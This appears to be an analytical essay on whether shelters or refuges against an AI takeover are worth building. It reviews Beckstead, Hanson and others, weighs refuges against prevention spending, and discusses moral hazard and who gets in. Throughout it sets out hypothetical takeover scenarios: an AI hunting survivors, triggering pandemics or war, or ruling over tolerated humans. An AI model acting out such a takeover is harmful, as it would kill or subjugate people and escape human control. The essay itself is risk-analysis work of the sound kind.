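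Estimates of how many people a long space voyage would need, a similar problem, vary widely. The physicists Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi calculated that 98 people could be enough for a journey of more than 6,000 years. The anthropologist John Moore suggested about 160, and another anthropologist, Cameron Smith, suggested 14,000 to 44,000. The lowest estimate assumes strict rules about who has children with whom, while the highest leaves a large margin for disasters and lost genetic variety. For people leaving a shelter, the low figures show at most what might be possible with careful planning and good luck.

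Small groups can also fail for non-genetic reasons. In 1790, fewer than 30 people settled on Pitcairn Island, some of them mutineers from HMS *Bounty* and the rest Polynesians. Within about ten years all but one of the men had died, most of them violently. The women and children survived, and by 1856 the island had almost 200 people. But an earlier Polynesian settlement on Pitcairn had disappeared before the mutineers arrived, so the later success does not show that such a small group would usually survive.

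Skills can disappear faster than genetic variety. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many older members of an isolated Inuit community in north-west Greenland. The survivors did not know how to make kayaks, bows or fishing spears, and lived without them for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them how to make them again. A shelter's manuals would not fully prevent such losses. The best protection would be contact with other groups, but people in hiding would have to avoid it.

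Children born inside would need to learn the skills for living on the surface from adults who had not used them for years. Contact with other people would also expose the children to new infections. On Tristan da Cunha, a remote island in the South Atlantic, visiting ships used to set off waves of colds. Children who get little daylight are more likely to become short-sighted, and some of those raised underground might be frightened by open spaces or crowds.

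Children raised in the shelter would also inherit their parents' beliefs about the adversary. Onoda recalled growing up with slogans about fighting to the end and a hundred million deaths for Japan. Parents who taught their children that every message from outside was a lie might keep them safe for years, but the children could then reject a true all-clear even more readily than Onoda did. Parents would do better to teach them the codes, the reasons for the codes, and what evidence should change their minds.

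The land outside might have changed as well. Fields could have become forest, old wells could be dry, and an AI's industry might have heated or polluted the area. The occupants could at least measure most of these changes, as earlier shelter occupants measured fallout. A thermometer, a radiation meter and tests of the air and water would show whether people could live there or should move elsewhere first.

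An AI might let the people live outside without ever giving up control. If they settled in a village that the AI tolerated, they would have emerged from the shelter. But if the AI stopped them from governing themselves or rebuilding industry, this would not be the recovery that a refuge is meant to support.

The people inside would need to decide what they were waiting for before they could judge the evidence. Suppose they saw a 20% chance that the AI had lost control, a 40% chance that it was in control but tolerated people, and a 40% chance that it was still hunting people. Those who would accept a quiet life under the AI should then see a 60% chance that leaving would turn out well, while those who would come out only to a free world should see a 20% chance. More evidence about the AI would not settle that disagreement, which might divide the people who chose to enter the shelter from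 the children born there.

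## Is a refuge against AI takeover worth building?

The first arguments for refuges were about human extinction in general rather than AI, and the main reply to them dismissed AI in two sentences.

### The general case

*Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (Matheny, 2007) argued that lowering even a very small chance of extinction could be worth a great deal, because extinction would prevent all future human lives. In a passage that Beckstead quotes, Matheny suggested that refuges on Earth might be more cost-effective than refuges in space. He knew of no refuge that was self-sufficient, remote and permanently occupied. A hundred people might be enough to repopulate the Earth, since fewer than 100 founders originally populated the Americas and Polynesia. This would take thousands of years, which he considered a small setback compared with extinction.

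The economist Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, worked out when a refuge could make a difference. If everyone is about equally vulnerable, a disaster slightly worse than one that kills most people will kill everybody, and there will hardly ever be a small group for a refuge to save. If people differ a lot in their distance from the disaster, their stores or their health, the number of survivors shrinks more gradually. He models the second possibility as

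1/D = 1/S + 1/T

where T is the world's population, D is the number of deaths, and S is the disaster's severity, which for small disasters is roughly the death toll. The number of survivors is then T²/(S + T), so even a disaster with a severity of ten times the world's population would leave about 9% of people alive.

Hanson used the pattern of deaths in past wars to estimate that the yearly chance of a disaster that kills everyone is less than one in three million. He put the yearly chance of one that leaves fewer than 100 people, which he took as the minimum for recovery, at one in 500,000. If there were no differences between people, the yearly chance of extinction would be about one in a thousand. These figures extend the pattern far beyond any war on record, so they are more useful for explaining the argument than as estimates.

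Hanson proposed stocking a refuge with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers and the tools they use. They could take turns living in a protected region outside to keep up their skills. He argued that a hundred survivors could not run an industrial society, and perhaps not even a farming one. Their machines would soon break, and most of their books would describe things they could not do. They would probably have to hunt and gather until there were enough of them to farm, and he thought their descendants could return to today's population and productivity within 20,000 years. He also wanted to test refuges by isolating people near them for long periods and seeing whether they could return to a simple way of life.

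In 2014 Karim Jebari argued for refuges on the grounds that nobody can list every possible catastrophe. Engineers add barriers and separate compartments to a system partly to limit failures they did not foresee. Jebari thought isolated underground refuges that were always occupied could do the same for humanity. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) adds that a refuge should be secret, pleasant to live in, easy enough to reach and able to monitor the world outside.

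### Beckstead's objection

Beckstead describes a refuge as a bet that a global catastrophe will occur, that the people inside will survive it, and that they will then be able to help civilisation recover in a way that nobody outside could manage without them. He reviews the catastrophes other researchers had proposed and finds few that meet the last two conditions.

| Type of catastrophe | Examples | Why a refuge might not matter |
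|---|---|---|
| "Overkill" | Runaway AI, alien invasion | The people inside would die too |
| "Underkill" | Earthquakes, hurricanes | Plenty of people and supplies would survive elsewhere |
| Very long environmental damage | Climate change, supernovae | The damage would outlast the refuge |
| Intense destruction | Engineered pandemics, cobalt bombs | It would be hard to kill everyone except the people inside |
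| Global food crisis | Asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear winter | Grain stores and livestock elsewhere would hold far more food |
| Social collapse | Very severe wars or pandemics | Many farmers and hunters would survive outside |

A new refuge would also have to improve on places that already protect people. Beckstead lists Switzerland's 300,000 communal bunkers and the 59 nuclear submarines that the United States had in 2014. Each submarine had a crew of more than 100 and could stay underwater for over 90 days. He also counts more than 100 isolated peoples who prefer to be left alone and live without modern industry.

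Beckstead still thinks a refuge might have some value in a food crisis or social collapse. It would hold a tiny share of the world's food and skills, but it might be the only place where people had all of them together and were used to cooperating. Even so, he guesses that money would do more good spent on biosecurity, nuclear security or ways of producing food after a disaster. Open Philanthropy's *Improving Disaster Shelters to Increase the Chances of Recovery* reaches a similar conclusion, but the grant-maker relied on Beckstead's research, so its agreement adds little independent support.

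Jebari has replied that a refuge could be valuable even if many people survived elsewhere. *Islands as refuges* (Turchin and Green, 2019) reports that he told a 2017 workshop that refuges could pass on culture and give scattered survivors somewhere to gather. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) describes one way people could die out. Hunter-gatherers could starve because they have no stored food, while people in rich countries could run out of stored food before learning to hunt and gather. A refuge with both food and hunters might prevent this.

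### Is AI always "overkill"?

Beckstead assumes that a runaway AI could easily destroy the people in a refuge. He does not distinguish between kinds of AI, or between an AI that wins and one that fails.

He is probably right in the case of a very capable AI that hunts people. Hanson's argument for refuges requires some people to be much harder to kill than others. Unlike an earthquake, such an AI can keep searching for the people it missed, which removes that difference.

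The forum writer A. Nobody goes further and argues that nobody would survive. On this view, there would be no habitable world to come back to, and an AI would not tolerate even one survivor, whose descendants might someday threaten it. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Is it time to talk about AI doomsday prepping yet* also expects that either everyone will live or everyone will die. Another participant disagrees, arguing that a plan to kill everyone would take more research, data and computing than a quick plan to kill most people. An AI with other uses for those resources might settle for the quick plan.

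This reply exposes a weak step in A. Nobody's argument, the assumption that an AI would make any effort, however great, to remove a tiny risk. But a more capable AI would need less effort to remove it, so the reply offers most hope against an AI that is only just strong enough to win.

A refuge would add little after a failed takeover either, for the opposite reason. If people shut the AI down after it had killed a billion of them, billions would still be alive. Farmers in remote areas would have food, and engineers outside the refuge would know how to restart the power grid. The people in the refuge might be safer during the fighting, but humanity would not depend on them to recover.

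A nuclear war started by an AI would probably also leave many survivors. Beckstead cites a 1979 estimate by the US Office of Technology Assessment that an all-out war would kill 35–77% of Americans and 20–40% of Russians within 30 days. Islands far from the targets would have many more people and much more farmland than any bunker.

However, the war might not remove the AI. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario in which the survivors of a global war live comfortably under two AI systems, which kill them once the economy no longer needs human workers. In that scenario, the islanders and anyone who left a refuge when the fighting stopped would be killed too.

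A refuge could matter much more if an AI released an engineered pandemic and then broke down. It could not then carry out the follow-up attacks that RAND's researchers thought it would need. If its power stations failed within a year or two, survivors could recover without having to defeat it. Submarine crews would run out of food within months. Islands and isolated peoples might escape infection, but they would have no protection if aircraft or animals carried the disease to them. People in a refuge with filtered air and several years of food would have a better chance, and they might also know how to rebuild industry.

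Beckstead's analysis does not rule out this case. He names engineered pandemics as one of the few catastrophes that might leave the people in a refuge as the only survivors. He considers only one catastrophe at a time, whereas a pandemic followed by an AI's collapse combines two of the categories in his table. The case is still narrow, because the disease has to reach nearly everyone outside and the AI has to fail before it finds the refuge.

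If an AI ignored people, living somewhere remote could be as good as living in a refuge. One participant in the LessWrong discussion recommends a hut in a distant forest, with stone tools, no electricity and no valuable minerals underneath. That would work only while the planet remained habitable, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warns that an unstoppable AI could eventually change it too much for people to survive. A sealed refuge might then keep people alive some years longer than the forest would, but recovery would depend on the AI's industry stopping before the damage became permanent.

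### What have people proposed for AI?

Very few refuge projects are specifically about AI. In the Effective Altruism Forum's *Refuges* list of posts and papers, no title mentions AI, and most entries that name a threat are about pandemics or nuclear war.

One project on the list, Survival Sanctuaries, does have a connection to it through James Norris, who announced the project in February 2025. Norris also leads the International AI Governance Alliance and the Center for Existential Safety, according to *Humanity's final four years?*, a Lifeboat Foundation podcast page. He therefore campaigns for prevention while preparing in case it fails, which is reasonable if the refuge takes little time or money from the campaign.

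A December 2024 post on the same list estimates that a shelter against mirror bacteria might cost as little as $10,000 per person in materials. Such a shelter could also protect people from some pandemics that an AI might cause, but an AI searching for shelters could easily attack one with fans and filters.

*Preserving and continuing alignment research*, a LessWrong proposal, has a different aim, which is to use archives and havens to continue research on making AI follow human intentions after a nuclear war or pandemic. Such a disaster might delay advanced AI by decades or centuries, and researchers in the havens could use that time. They would live where farming or fishing produced surplus food, alongside people with the skills to run the community.

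A commenter went further and suggested that such a shock might be one of the few remaining ways for humanity to survive advanced AI. Another asked why people who believed that would not try to cause one. The proposal says it would be best if as many people as possible survived, and it recommends supporting groups that work on feeding everyone after a disaster. Anyone who raises money for such a haven should still answer the question, because donors and neighbours will ask it too.

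The havens would be much less suitable for an AI takeover. The author asked interested researchers to send in their locations so that someone could bring them to safety. Collecting these locations is sensible before a pandemic, but it would give a hostile AI a list of the people most likely to oppose it.

### What was Sutskever's bunker for?

In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, told his team, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI". *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2025) reports the quotation from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, which draws on interviews with about 90 current and former OpenAI employees. People who were present said Sutskever added that nobody would have to go into the bunker. Neither he nor OpenAI answered Fortune's request for comment.

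According to Hetzner and Ivanova, Sutskever talked about a bunker because he thought governments all over the world would want such a powerful technology, and that the researchers who built it would need protection. One researcher who was there told Hao that Sutskever and some others expected AGI to bring about "literally a rapture", so he may have had more than governments in mind, but nothing in the article suggests that he expected the bunker to keep out a hostile AI.

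A strong, guarded building could protect people from a kidnapping or a raid for hours or days, until friendly forces arrived. It would be much less useful against a government prepared to besiege it. That government would probably want the scientists alive, which would make bombing less likely but give it a strong reason to wait outside. The plan would also gather the most valuable people in one known place. The remark is not absurd as a security measure, but it is weak support for a refuge for waiting out an AI takeover.

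### How does a refuge compare with other spending?

Turchin's *Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks* calls preventing a catastrophe Plan A and surviving it Plan B. It compares methods by their chance of success, whether they would be ready in time, what else the money could fund, and any risk they create.

Cost depends heavily on whether people live in the refuge all the time. At $10,000 per person, materials for 100 people would cost $1 million. Paying those people an illustrative wage of $50,000 a year to live there would cost $150 million over thirty years. An empty refuge would be far cheaper, but it would work only if people had enough warning to reach it, and an AI planning a takeover would try not to give any. The same $150 million could buy filtered shelter for about 15,000 people, if the estimate for materials is right and those people could install the materials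 themselves.

A calculation with invented probabilities shows what a refuge has to compete with. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an AI takeover, and the refuge has a 20% chance of bringing its occupants through one. Suppose also that in 2% of those cases, nobody elsewhere could have recovered without them. The chance that the refuge saves humanity is then

10% × 20% × 2% = 0.04%, or one in 2,500.

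Prevention could reduce the risk of extinction as much as the refuge would by lowering the chance of takeover from 10% to 9.84%, if a quarter of takeovers would cause extinction, as Greenblatt estimates. If takeovers killed half of humanity on average, lowering the chance of takeover by that much would also prevent more than six million expected deaths, whereas the refuge would save about two of its 100 occupants on average.

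People who care almost entirely about future generations might see the refuge and the prevention as equally good. Beckstead similarly says that refuges have an unimpressive cost per life saved but might have a low cost per future generation. Anyone who also gives much weight to people alive today should strongly prefer the prevention.

The 2% is the most disputed number. A sceptic who thinks that either the refuge will fall with everyone else or many people outside it will survive too would put it far lower. A supporter worried about pandemics might say 20%, and prevention would then have to lower the chance of takeover to 8.4% to match the refuge. Supporters can also argue that builders can estimate what a refuge would cost, while nobody knows the cost of lowering the chance of takeover by a sixth of a percentage point. A refuge could also help after catastrophes unrelated to AI, as Jebari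 argued.

Incident response and wider resilience would help many more people than a refuge would. Gruetzemacher proposes building a hardware check into robots that stops them working unless they regularly receive authorisation from equipment under human control. He also wants governments to prepare food, medicine and power supplies for the harm that an emergency shutdown would cause. If leaders expected a shutdown to kill hundreds of millions of people, they might hesitate until it was too late. Better supplies would make them more willing to act, and an AI considering a takeover would have to account for that. A refuge for 100 people would do almost nothing to help the rest of the population through a shutdown.

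Gruetzemacher thinks food is a good place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe. Denkenberger and colleagues compared spending on such work with spending on AI safety, and their results favoured food. Those results depend on expert guesses about how much each dollar reduces the danger, and the paper dates from 2022, when AI systems were much less capable than they are now. But better food supplies would also help in a nuclear winter or a volcanic eruption, so the value of the spending would not depend on any one forecast about AI.

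Preserving knowledge is cheaper still. The LessWrong proposal is to give people around the world small grants to hide copies of an archive. Commenters discussed etching text onto stainless steel or glass. One warned that a millimetre of corrosion, which hardly matters in a thick steel beam, would erase letters a tenth of a millimetre deep. Many copies in ordinary places would be harder for an AI to destroy than a single library in a bunker, though Hanson would say that a very small group of survivors could not use most of the knowledge.

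Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) suggests making ordinary buildings safer instead. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, was answering a scenario in which AI kills nearly everyone by about 2030. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by then, the second-strongest can fit the world's buildings with sensors, lamps and filters. These defences would protect far more people than any refuge and would reduce ordinary disease in the meantime. They would fail if the second AI were also hostile, or if the first could switch them off. Simple hand-operated filters would avoid part of that problem.

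### Could a refuge make a takeover more likely?

In *Step this way and escape the apocalypse*, the writer Douglas Rushkoff describes billionaires who asked him to assess their bunker plans. He thinks they want enough money to protect themselves from the damage they do while making it. Similarly, if the people who decide how fast to develop AI believe they have somewhere safe to go, they may accept more danger for everybody else.

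In the example above, if the refuge made developers careless enough to raise the chance of takeover from 10% to 10.16%, it would cancel its own benefit to humanity's survival, and millions more people would die on average. A public refuge that no AI company controlled would carry less of this risk. Honest advertising would also reduce the risk, because developers who understood how poor their odds of surviving inside were would have little reason to feel safe.

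Companies that sell bunkers have the opposite incentive. The Independent reports prices from about $20,000 for a small shelter to $3 million for an apartment in a former missile silo in Kansas. Holistic News' *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?* discusses AI experts who warn of disaster, including one who also offers a bunker for $39,000. This does not prove bad faith, since someone who sincerely expects a catastrophe might well build shelters. But a buyer should ask which dangers the bunker has been tested against, because sellers can test doors and filters against smoke or germs, but nobody can test a bunker against an AI trying to get in.

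### Who would get in?

High prices would fill a refuge with rich people, whether or not they could farm, repair a pump or have children. Government selection can go wrong too. Beckstead notes that Mount Weather, an American government bunker, was at first all-male, which would have made repopulating the country impossible.

The LessWrong proposal calls for a priority list of researchers and clear rules for admitting anyone else, since a haven that took in too many people could run out of food. One commenter warned that the public would see an ark for a privileged few, like the spaceship in the film *Don't Look Up*. The author hoped people would recognise the difference between saving oneself and continuing research meant to protect humanity. That difference is real, but people left outside would have to take the word of researchers who had selected themselves.

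Hanson's plan to bring in hunter-gatherers led to a much harsher dispute. In a 2020 article, Audra Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury accused him of proposing to imprison and enslave people of colour so that white society could recover. Hanson replied in *Bizarre Accusations* that he meant to hire skilled people and pay whatever it took to gain their consent, and that he did not much care about their race. His original chapter does not mention force, and its suggestion that people could rotate in and out fits paid work better than imprisonment. But it also does not mention pay or who would be in charge. Before the catastrophe, a hired farmer could quit at the end of any contract, but once the door closed, leaving might endanger everyone inside, and the employer's wages would be worthless.
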